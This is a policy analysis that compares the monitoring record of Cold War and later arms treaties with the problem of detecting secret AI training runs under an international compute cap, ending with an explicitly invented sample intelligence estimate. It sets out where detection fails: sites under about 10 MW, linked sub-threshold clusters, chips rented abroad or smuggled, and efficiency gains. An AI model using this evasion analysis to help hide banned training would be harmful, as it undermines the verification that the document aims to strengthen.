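Events since 1991 are better evidence. The Soviet Union collapsed seven months after the last declared SS-20 was eliminated, and its officers, records and bases passed to several new governments, some of them on bad terms with Moscow. No undeclared SS-20 has come to light publicly. If an analyst in 1988 had given a 30% probability to a hidden stock of 300, and such a stock had a 70% chance of being exposed in the following decades, the formula for a clean record would put the probability at about 11% today. The DIA was probably wrong, though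 five hidden missiles would have been much easier to keep secret than 300.

The surprise involved a smaller missile, the shorter-range SS-23, which the Soviet Union had agreed to eliminate. In early 1990, after Communist rule had collapsed in Eastern Europe, it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23s. Moscow said it had handed them over before signing the treaty. Whether this was a breach was open to argument, because the treaty bound only the Soviet Union and the United States. The public, at least, did not learn of the missiles until more than two years after the signing.

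From July 1988, American inspectors could visit Soviet missile sites in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, but they had no right to inspect those countries' own forces. The public debate that year was about SS-20s hidden inside the Soviet Union, and hardly anyone asked about missiles given to allies.

### Russia's 9M729 cruise missile

The clearest violation of the INF Treaty came roughly 20 years after it was signed, and Russia designed the test programme to look legal. The treaty banned ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It did not ban the same missiles on ships or aircraft, and it let either country test those from a fixed launcher on land.

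In late November 2018, Daniel Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, told journalists how Russia had exploited this (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*). Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which would have been legal for a missile meant for ships. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which would have been legal for a short-range missile. Together, the flights let Russia develop a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile ground launcher.

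An analyst who saw only one kind of test could have found an innocent explanation for it. Detecting the violation required knowing that both tests used the same missile, and the 9M729 closely resembled others that the same design bureau was developing. Coats thought Russia had counted on parallel tests of permitted missiles at the same site to hide the violation. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggested that this partly explains why the Obama administration had not published conclusive evidence earlier.

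Coats described the evasion but not the intelligence that exposed it. The United States gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of companies involved, but Russia kept asking for more. Coats believed it was trying to find out how it had been caught. Analysts presumably relied on national technical means and other secret sources. The inspectors at the Votkinsk factory gate could stay for at most 13 years, so they had left before Russia began developing the missile.

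The dates below come from Coats and from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, which draws partly on press reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Probably by the mid-2000s | Russia begins secret development |
| Late 2000s | Flight tests begin |
| 2008 | US officials identify activity that raises concerns, according to press reports |
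| Late 2011 | The Obama administration begins telling members of Congress |
| 2013 | Washington raises the matter with Moscow |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly declares a violation |
| By 2015 | Russia completes its flight tests |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile, according to press reports |
| Late 2017 | Washington publishes the missile's name |
| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends after the United States withdraws |

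The agencies seem to have noticed something within a year or two of the first flights, but the public accusation came about six years after that first concern. The public record doesn't show when in that period their suspicion became confidence. The 2014 announcement was a verification judgment, and Coats said such judgments were for policy officials to make.

The agencies did well by Paul Nitze's standard of detecting a violation in time to respond, with about eight years' warning before deployment. Washington used little of that time, first calling for a meeting of the treaty's compliance commission in October 2016 and announcing research on a comparable American missile only in December 2017.

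One reason may be that officials disagreed about whether the missile mattered. In early 2017 Defense Secretary James Mattis said the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". By October 2018 he was calling the situation "untenable". If his first assessment was right, the United States had met the test of military significance even though the treaty ended.

Russia still denied the charge. It said the missile had a maximum range below 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it showed the canister to foreign military attachés. American and NATO officials stayed away, arguing that no one could tell the missile's range from a canister on display. No independent body has settled the matter, and the American intelligence behind the charge is secret. But according to Coats, Russia did not acknowledge the missile's existence until Washington had published its name, which makes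 its other denials hard to believe.

### Russian tests too small to prove

The 1999 test ban debate ended with signals from Novaya Zemlya still unexplained, and the dispute about Russia has changed little since. In 2001, American intelligence analysts still disagreed about whether Russia was conducting low-yield tests there.

In May 2019 the DIA's director, Robert Ashley, said in a speech that Russia was probably not observing its testing moratorium in line with the American zero-yield standard. Asked to elaborate, he spoke of Russia's capability to conduct tests that would violate that standard, which is a weaker claim. About two weeks later the agency said more firmly that the US government had assessed that Russia had conducted tests with a nuclear yield.

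The second statement no longer contained the word "probably". The agency published no date, yield or measurement with either statement, so outsiders could not tell whether analysts had become more certain or officials had only dropped the word.

The State Department repeated the accusation in its yearly compliance reports, including the April 2025 edition, according to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* complained that an earlier edition offered little evidence. As with the SS-20 estimates in 1988, outsiders judging Russia's alleged tests still have to trust an agency whose reasoning they cannot see.

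### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020 (Conference on Disarmament, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). He said China had used decoupling to hide its tests and had prepared for tests of "hundreds of tons", but he gave no yield for the 2020 test.

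Eleven days later a colleague, Christopher Yeaw, gave more details, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. He said a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nor test site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, and said the data did not fit a mining blast.

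The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs the international network, had to respond without having seen any secret American evidence. Its head, Robert Floyd, changed his emphasis over four months:

- In October 2025, before the accusation, CTBTO (2025) quoted him as saying that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet".
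- On the day of DiNanno's speech, CTBTO (2026) gave a lower limit of about 500 tons, and Floyd said the network had detected no event on 22 June 2020 "consistent with the characteristics" of a nuclear test.
- On 17 February, in a further CTBTO statement, he said the network had in fact recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below 500 tons, and the data could not show what had caused them.

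The October claim was too strong because it had no lower limit. The two February statements are compatible, but someone who read only the first would probably have concluded that the instruments had recorded nothing. On 11 February, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, used the first statement to rebut the accusation, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The second, fuller statement came six days later and supported neither government's position.

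As a rough check, Ringdal's relation for the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan converts a seismic magnitude of 2.75 to about 5 tons of explosive in hard rock. The State Department estimates 10 tons. Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, published by the German research institute SWP, considers how a cavity would change that estimate. If a cavity weakened the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield was 200 to 400 tons.

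Rombach argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons points to a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. But that estimate assumes there was a cavity. Without one, the signal fits 10 tons of ordinary explosive, so its size alone cannot show that the event was nuclear. Rombach also argues that the second signal could be the cavity collapsing, and he concludes that the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive.

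The location is also in dispute. Yeaw and Rombach place the event at the test site, whereas the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) puts the CTBTO's two positions more than 100 kilometres from it. Those positions are also about 59 kilometres apart, although an explosion and the collapse of its cavity should occur in the same place. Weak signals give poor locations, so this doesn't disprove the American account, but the published coordinates cannot be used to support it.

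Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's data from 21 to 23 June for other events in the region by looking for signals shaped like those of past events nearby. The official bulletin listed one event in those three days. The new search produced 30, including 12 on 22 June, but no analyst has reviewed them yet.

Two-thirds of the 30 events occurred between 6:00 and 15:00 UTC, which suggested to Kitov that most came from open-pit mines and other industry. The two events Floyd described fell within the same hours, at 9:18 UTC, or 17:18 in Beijing. A tester could also choose working hours, but the region produces perhaps ten small events a day, so any one signal has many possible innocent explanations. That makes it more important to know what evidence besides the seismic record convinced Washington.

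Some of that evidence may exist. A former senior US official told CNN that information about the 2020 test had been declassified, KION reported. The April 2025 compliance report did not mention Chinese testing, so either the assessment changed over the next ten months or the government had been keeping it secret. DiNanno spoke the day after New START expired, and Rombach thinks the timing was no coincidence. In August 2026 Yeaw cited the suspected tests as grounds for preparing to resume American ones, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*. The accusation could be true even if the government had a political motive for publishing it, but such a motive is a reason to want the evidence.

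An on-site inspection might have settled the matter in 2020, when any radioactive traces were fresh. But the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, which still requires nine ratifications, including those of China and the United States. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026) noted that no other government had confirmed the allegation and doubted that anyone could now resolve it objectively. *US says it conducted experiment* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the United States set off an underground chemical explosion on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect low-yield tests.

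### New START after the inspections stopped

Russia committed its best-established breach of New START openly, so the United States did not have to detect it. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to let them resume in 2022, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to stay within the main limits.

The State Department told Congress in early 2023 that Russia's refusal to allow inspections was a violation. It also said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout the previous year, though it did not think Russia had gone far above that limit. Christopher Bond had warned in 2010 that obstruction would have this effect.

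By then inspectors had worked for about nine years, and the State Department had found Russia in compliance in its annual reports for that period. By the sampling arithmetic, the inspectors would almost certainly have found a mismatch if Russia had kept 40 of its 400 or so missiles overloaded throughout. That evidence went out of date once the visits ended. If Russia had added warheads in 2021, the earlier inspections would not have shown it, and analysts would have had to rely on satellite intelligence about bases and assumptions about motive.

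No large Russian excess over the warhead limit has become public. In his speech the day after the treaty expired, DiNanno criticised it for leaving out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, Russia's new types of weapon and all of China's nuclear weapons, but he did not say that Russia had exceeded the limit. An administration that wanted to justify letting the treaty expire had good reason to mention an excess if it knew of one, but after six years without inspections it might not have known.

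New START expired on 5 February 2026, so any Russian build-up since then is legal. Rose Gottemoeller, its chief US negotiator, told a Senate committee two days earlier that a "rapid Russian upload campaign" would hurt the United States, which also faces a growing Chinese arsenal. Russia's foreign minister said on 11 February that Russia would hold its forces steady for the time being if the United States did the same. American analysts now have to check that promise without declarations or inspectors.

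### What would not appear in the record

The cases fall into different categories, and there are few of them.

| Case | Start | Became public | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden SS-20s | Before 1988, if they existed | January 1988, as an estimate | None found |
| SS-23s in Eastern Europe | Before December 1987, according to Moscow | Early 1990 | Found late; breach disputed |
| 9M729 | Tests from the late 2000s | July 2014 | Found early, announced late; Russia denies it |
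| Russian low-yield tests | Unknown | 2019, as an official claim | Disputed |
| Chinese test | June 2020, if it happened | February 2026 | Disputed |
| New START inspections | 2022 | Immediately | Open breach |

The table cannot include violations that American intelligence missed completely, a point Jake Garn made about SALT I in 1979. The 9M729 case shows that analysts can uncover a carefully disguised missile programme, but the table cannot show how often they fail.

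Estimating the agencies' detection rate would take a source of information independent of American intelligence, such as defectors, opened archives or a new government. If those sources revealed ten violations and the agencies had already known about seven, the estimated rate would be around 70%, assuming those ten were no easier or harder to detect than other violations. There are almost no such cases for the treaties here. With two cases, one of them already known to the agencies, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 1% to 99%.

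The few independent disclosures are not very reassuring. The SS-23s came to light after the governments holding them had changed. Western agencies suspected the Soviet biological weapons programme, which broke a 1972 convention, but learned much of its scale from a scientist who defected in 1989. Kitov writes that the Soviet Union hid one nuclear explosion in an underground cavity from every seismic station outside the country. The explosion predated the test ban, so it did not violate it, but outsiders know of it partly because scientists from the former Soviet programme later published the data. Kitov's own search of the 2020 recordings is another warning. The first official pass had listed only one of the 30 small events, though the bulletin was not designed to be complete at that size.

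The record also leaves out states that considered cheating but decided against it because they expected to be caught. If monitoring deterred all cheating, the record would show no violations, just as it would if the state had never wanted to cheat or if monitoring had missed every violation. Mistaken accusations do appear in the record, as when Reagan charged that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit and his successor withdrew the charge.

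Recent violations are missing simply because the United States can take years to make an accusation public. It publicly accused Russia over the 9M729 missile about six years after its first concern, and it accused China more than five and a half years after the test it dates to June 2020. At that pace, a violation that American analysts first noticed in 2022 would become public in about 2028.

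## What is known about detecting secret AI training

No treaty limits the size of the AI models a government may train, so there are no past violations to use in estimating how many would be caught. Researchers have had to start with what a large training run requires and ask which of those things an outsider could detect.

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers while it processes a very large amount of text or other data. Thousands of specialised chips do this together for weeks or months. Researchers measure the total calculation, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Because chips differ in speed, researchers often count them in "H100-equivalents", so a chip three times as fast as Nvidia's widely used H100 counts as three. A covert training run is one that a government carries out secretly in breach of an agreed limit.

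### Worked example: a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose an agreement prohibits training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and a government secretly completes one of that size in 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips must together perform about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If each chip does 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly a third of an H100's advertised maximum, the run needs about 165,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for servers, network and cooling, the chips draw about 230 megawatts (MW).

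These assumptions fit real equipment fairly well. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, describes a data centre of similar size in *Google Omaha*, a September 2026 entry in its directory. Epoch estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents, uses 237 MW for its computing equipment and cost $9 billion. At the same cost per H100-equivalent, the example would need about $7.5 billion of buildings and equipment.

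A site like that no longer stands out by its size. The largest of the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI was tracking in July 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At the speed assumed above, it could finish the example run in about 11 days. A government could therefore break the limit at a known data centre. Inspectors would have to check what known sites are doing as well as look for unknown ones.

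### Signs of a run

| What the run needs | Satellite images | Records | People who might know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nothing once they are indoors | Makers' sales, customs declarations, cloud contracts | Brokers, sales staff, installers |
| Electricity | Substations, backup generators | Grid connections, meter readings | Utility staff |
| Building and cooling | Land clearing, construction, cooling equipment | Building permits | Contractors |
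| Engineers | Almost nothing | Job changes | Colleagues |
| The calculation itself | Almost nothing | Power meters and computer logs at a known site | Staff |
| The finished model | Nothing | Public releases | Staff and users |

A War on the Rocks article on test ban history and AI limits calls training compute "moderately transparent", because data centres and their power sources are visible from outside. That is fair for the buildings, but satellites are little help in finding out what the chips inside are calculating, which is what the agreement would limit.

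### Finding the building

Epoch AI says an AI data centre can be recognised from above by its cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. Its researchers also follow construction, which takes months or years, and estimate computing capacity partly from the cooling equipment. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, estimates based on cooling can be wrong by a factor of two, and in November 2025 Epoch's map covered about 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide.

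That 15% is not a detection rate. Epoch AI deliberately began with large sites, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered only 13 of the biggest in the United States. Its researchers usually learned of a site from public sources, then checked it against images and permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise treats images as an independent check on public listings. Neither project shows how often a search would find an unannounced data centre.

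A better test is to search images without a lead. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a classifier by Joshua Clymer that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence, since a method that recognised half of such sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16.

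But Koopmanschap and Barten give a physical reason to expect a limit near there. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, and a 10 MW data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A site with a tenth as many chips uses the same kind of cooling as hospitals and supermarkets.

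Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open study. Intelligence agencies with better images may be more successful. The classifier was also looking for data centres whose owners had made no effort to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, with active concealment, nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. The 165,000 chips in the example are above that range.

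Searches for data centres can also produce many false alarms. If analysts searched a million buildings, 1,000 of them data centres, with a method that wrongly flagged 1% of the others, they would get about 10,000 false alarms, or ten for every real data centre. They would need another source of information to tell which flagged buildings were data centres. Test ban analysts have the same problem with small seismic events.

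Electricity records could help, because a data centre draws power steadily day and night while most commercial buildings do not. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, and American officials had identified 137 such mines in the United States alone, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A foreign government would also need the utility's cooperation, or a source inside it, to see the records.

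### Checking a known site

Inspectors who have located a data centre still have to learn whether it is training a banned model or doing something permitted, such as answering users' questions. Epoch AI notes that the same sites may run experiments, train models or serve them to users, and in its Omaha entry it marks even the site's likely user as "speculative".

Inspectors could learn much more from a power meter at the site. In simulations, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports flagging at least 96% of training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, using five-minute windows of power data. A day has 288 of these windows, so a 1% error rate in each would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site. A rule that counts the flagged windows over a whole day works better, raising only two false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest runs. These results are promising for monitored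 sites, but simulated data may be cleaner than real data, and inspectors must find a site before they can meter it.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Brundage and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of checking compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They conclude that states "could eventually" verify rules on large-scale AI this way, after significant research progress. They also consider using inspections and satellite or infrared images to find undeclared sites.

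If each of the six methods independently had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, which is an assumption and not a figure from Baker and colleagues, together they would have a 98% chance. But attached devices work only where inspectors have attached them, and many existing chips lack the security features. At a hidden site, that might leave only the three methods that rely on people, which together would have an 88% chance.

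### Counting the chips

Many researchers would rather track AI chips than search for the buildings that house them. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips and the memory and equipment needed to produce them, so an agreement could track new chips from the factory. Existing chips are harder to track because someone has to work out where the makers sent them.

Using public information, Epoch AI estimates chip sales, mostly from company revenue and news reports because manufacturers rarely publish exact numbers. It then assigns chips to owners where it can and puts the rest in a category called "Other". Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. They think further research could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million. That would set an upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, as the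 DCI's 1992 judgment did for undeclared missiles, but a loose one, because a million chips in one place could complete the example run in about 17 days.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through the end of 2025 in breach of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all China's AI compute. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The Chinese government may know about the smuggled chips and could declare them under an agreement. The chips may also be spread across many places.

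Business records sometimes reveal what officials have missed. The Decoder, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reported that project documents showed developers intended to use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in 39 planned data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China. According to TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*, none of the people familiar with American smuggling investigations who spoke to Bloomberg had known about the construction. They may not have known everything the intelligence agencies knew. Nvidia objected that asking for restricted chips on a web page is very different from running a data centre. The documents also don't show whether the developers received the chips.

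Customs records show where a chip went, which may not be where its user is. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 advanced chips. These rentals are legal under current American law and nobody is hiding them. But under an agreement, inspectors who visited every data centre in China would not see the rented chips, and would need the cloud companies' records.

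Outsiders know least about China's computing power, which matters most to American estimates. According to Epoch AI, its older database of chip clusters covered 10–20% of the world's computing power in early 2025, but only about 2% of the chips Nvidia had designed for sale in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the country's total as an open question. It tries to count every chip China obtained, while a companion article estimates the total from how much compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models.

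### Staff, and the model itself

A secret run also needs people who know about it. MIRI's report covers whistleblowers, interviews and other human sources alongside satellite and power-grid analysis. If 1,000 people knew and each had a 0.1% chance a year of telling a foreign government or a journalist, the chance that at least one did so within a year would be 63%. With 100 people, it would be under 10%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but a security service chooses who works on a secret project and can threaten all of them.

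Human sources matter more if a state trains a model across many small sites, which satellites would be less likely to find. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that such a network would need tens of thousands of installations, with technicians to set up and maintain them, and that nobody could guarantee that every technician would keep quiet. MIRI also expects a chip count at the start of an agreement to miss few chips. The argument about technicians is sensible for a network of that size, but it would be weaker if the same training needed only a few hundred installations. MIRI also has a stake in the argument, because the agreement it proposes depends on it.

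The last sign of secret training is the finished model. Analysts could compare a country's best model with the compute it has declared, much as the companion ChinaTalk article infers compute from models. A model that is too good for the declared compute would suggest a hidden run, but it might also mean that the developers had found a more efficient method. A government could also keep the model secret and use it only for its own purposes. By the time analysts detect a violation this way, it may be too late to undo it. An agreement can require a state to destroy a hidden missile, but a state required to delete a model could keep a copy of its files.

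### Estimates of what could stay hidden

The most explicit public estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that proposed a US–China agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) described the plan's central idea as a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries would develop AI more gradually. The group asked how much computing power China could secretly divert if it began a year before the deal and both countries acted competently.

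The group's estimate for a covert project was between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute, with 80% confidence, before the United States had "unambiguous evidence of violation". A reader quoted this range in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the group. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which a member of the group said did not yet allow for detection. The post says that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remained.

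Summaries of the plan sound firmer. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, says the authors estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox say about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. Neither figure is the chance of catching a covert run, since a state that wanted to cheat would use the remaining 1 or 2%.

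That remainder is large in absolute terms. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so 0.1–1.4% would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. If those chips could work together, this is how long they would take over the example run:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Days for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 200,000 (0.1%) | 83 |
| 1.5 million (median) | 11 |
| 2.8 million (1.4%) | 6 |

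So even the low end of the range would be enough to break a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in under 100 days. The AI Futures Project is still reassured, because declared projects would have far more compute than a hidden one. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that the hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This reasoning resembles Paul Nitze's standard, which tolerated violations too small to matter. The same figures offer little reassurance to someone who thinks a single banned run would be dangerous.

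"Unambiguous evidence" is also a demanding standard. As with Russia's 9M729 missile, suspicion might come years before proof. Accepting weaker evidence would presumably lower the estimate of how much compute a cheater could use, but it would also lead to more false alarms.

None of these estimates gives the chance of finding a run within a stated time, and the timing could matter a great deal. Suppose analysts have a 5% chance each month of noticing a secret project, which spends 18 months building a data centre and then 100 days on the training run. They have about a 66% chance of noticing the project before the run ends. If the data centre already exists and its owner has kept it hidden, they have only the 100 days, and their chance falls to about 16%. The 5% rate is invented, but the difference between the two results suggests that most opportunities to detect a run come before it starts.

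### How efficiency changes the estimate

All of this depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs, and that amount keeps falling as developers find training methods that reach the same result with fewer operations. If it falls by a factor of three each year, after two years the example run would need a ninth of the original equipment, or about 18,000 chips and 26 MW. That is still above the 10 MW at which Clymer's classifier worked, but it would fall below that level after about another ten months.

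The threefold figure has a wide margin of error. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024, from models released up to 2023, that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Recent progress may have been faster or slower, and gains on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

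| Yearly efficiency gain | Chips after two years | Power after two years | Time until the run needs only 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 51,000 | 71 MW | 5.3 years |
| 3 times | 18,000 | 26 MW | 2.9 years |
| 5.3 times | 5,900 | 8 MW | 1.9 years |

This range also makes it harder to detect a hidden run from the finished model. After two years, the slowest and fastest rates in the table give compute estimates that differ almost ninefold. If a model seemed to need three times as much compute as its developer had declared, analysts could not tell whether the developer had hidden some of the compute or had trained the model more efficiently than they assumed.

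Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt also grows about 1.6-fold a year. Epoch projects a similar gain at the Omaha site, where it expects computing capacity to rise from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028 while power rises only from 237 to 395 MW. Combined with a threefold gain in methods, this would bring the example run down to 10 MW in about two years. Only a state that can still obtain new chips would benefit, so tracking chips from the factory would remove this part of the problem even if it found no hidden site.

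Better methods also help a state that hid older chips before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement controls all new chips, inspectors need to find hidden ones only once, at the start. Suppose they miss 18,000 chips because a stock of that size looks harmless. With the methods available at the start, those chips would need about 900 days to complete the example run. Two years later, if methods improved threefold each year, they could reach the same result in 100 days.

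A limit fixed in FLOP would therefore have to fall over time to cover the same capabilities. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, existing proposals would start bans anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range. At the speeds in the worked example, a 100-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 330,000 chips and 460 MW. A 100-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 330 chips and less than half a megawatt, and no one expects satellites to find a site that small.

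The lowest of these limits, 10²⁴ FLOP, comes from MIRI's draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025). The draft relies on counting chips and monitoring clusters as small as 16 H100s, and would find existing ones by combining supply-chain records, power monitoring, inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers. In response to the objection that countries would cheat, the MIRI team argues that these measures make large covert projects hard to hide. But a covert project could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP without being large.

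The danger of a small hidden stock also depends on what the agreement lets everyone else do. World AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued, a hidden stock that stayed the same size would fall from 1% of the total to about 0.1% in two years, and declared projects would pull further ahead. This helps the AI Futures Project's plan, in which declared compute keeps growing. Under MIRI's proposed halt, declared projects would not advance, so a hidden one could catch up.

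MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. The compute a cheater needs might then fall more slowly. Research leaves much less to observe than a data centre does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with such restrictions, some aimed at covert projects. It ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits but does not estimate how often any of them would detect a violation.

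## How a monitoring estimate for an AI agreement could be written and used

No US intelligence estimate of how well the agencies could monitor a limit on AI training is public. The sample estimate below draws on the arms treaty record to assess an imaginary agreement that the United States and China have signed and the Senate is about to consider. The agreement would take effect only after the Senate approved it. It bans training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and it lowers this cap as training methods improve so that it keeps covering models of about the same ability. Each country declares its AI data centres, its stock of AI chips and every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents. Both also promise to stop research that would make training more efficient.

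### An invented estimate

> **This example is invented. No agency wrote it, and every judgment in it is made up.**
>
> *Monitoring the US–China training cap. Date: 1 January 2028. Expires: 31 October 2028.*
>
> *Size of violation.* The president's national security staff told us a secret project would matter if it could finish a training run at the cap within a year. This takes about 45,000 H100-equivalents. We estimated our chance of detecting each violation below before such a run ended.

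| Provision (invented) | Violation | Chance of detection under current Chinese practices | Chance under changed practices | Confidence in these figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No banned runs at declared data centres | One run at the cap | Very likely (90%) | Likely (60%) | Moderate |
| Complete chip inventories | 45,000 chips missing | Likely (70%) | Unlikely (35%) | Low |
| No undeclared clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents | 45,000 at hidden sites | Likely (75%) | Unlikely (25%) | Low |
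| No research on more efficient training | A method that cuts the compute needed by two-thirds | Very unlikely (10%) | Almost no chance (3%) | High |

> *Whole agreement.* A competent cheater would put undeclared chips in undeclared buildings. We would be unlikely (40%) to detect this before the run ended, because the same concealment might defeat both kinds of search.
>
> *Dissent.* One agency puts the chance of detection at 15%. It has the same evidence as the rest of us but assumes that China bought more chips through other countries before 2028.
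>
> *Motives.* The figures above do not depend on what China wants. We judge it unlikely (25%) that China would start such a project once the agreement took effect. We have low confidence in that judgment because we have few sources on Chinese leaders' plans.
>
> *What would change this estimate.* Six months of inspecting declared chip stocks would probably let us replace the low-confidence figures.

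### Why the specimen has these parts

The specimen gives the size of the violation first because every other figure depends on it. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so at the speed in the earlier worked example, completing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year takes about 45,000 chips. If the president's staff had worried only about runs that finish in 100 days, the project would have needed about 165,000 chips and been much easier to find. The Senate Intelligence Committee wanted a threshold of this kind for START, but the Joint Chiefs declined to give one. In the specimen, policy officials set the threshold so that analysts cannot pick a size they happen to be able to detect.

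Each provision has two figures because the 1992 findings on START used the words "under current practices" for only one task and left readers to guess whether they applied to the rest. A country could change its practices without breaking the agreement. China could keep five clusters of 9,000 chips, each too small for the cluster rule to apply, and try to link them for one run. It would still have to list the chips in its inventory, but inspectors would not know that the clusters were working together.

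The research provision shows why likelihood and confidence need separate columns. The agencies have almost no chance of detecting a secret improvement in training methods, and they are highly confident of this. The 1979 system used one word for each provision. A reader who saw "low" could not have known whether the agencies understood the weakness well or were guessing.

The dissent includes the agency's reasoning because senators in 1988 heard the Defense Intelligence Agency's number for SS-20s without the reasoning behind it. Senators reading this estimate could see that the dissenting agency has no extra evidence, and could ask why it assumes more smuggling.

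The judgment on the whole agreement is the chance that the agencies would notice a violation by the cheater's best route. The agencies' 1992 statement that they could monitor "most aspects" of START well gave little information about the aspects a cheater would choose. In the specimen, the best route breaks both the chip rule and the cluster rule. If the two searches were independent, the agencies would have about a 51% chance of noticing at least one violation. The specimen's 40% is lower to allow for some overlap between the searches.

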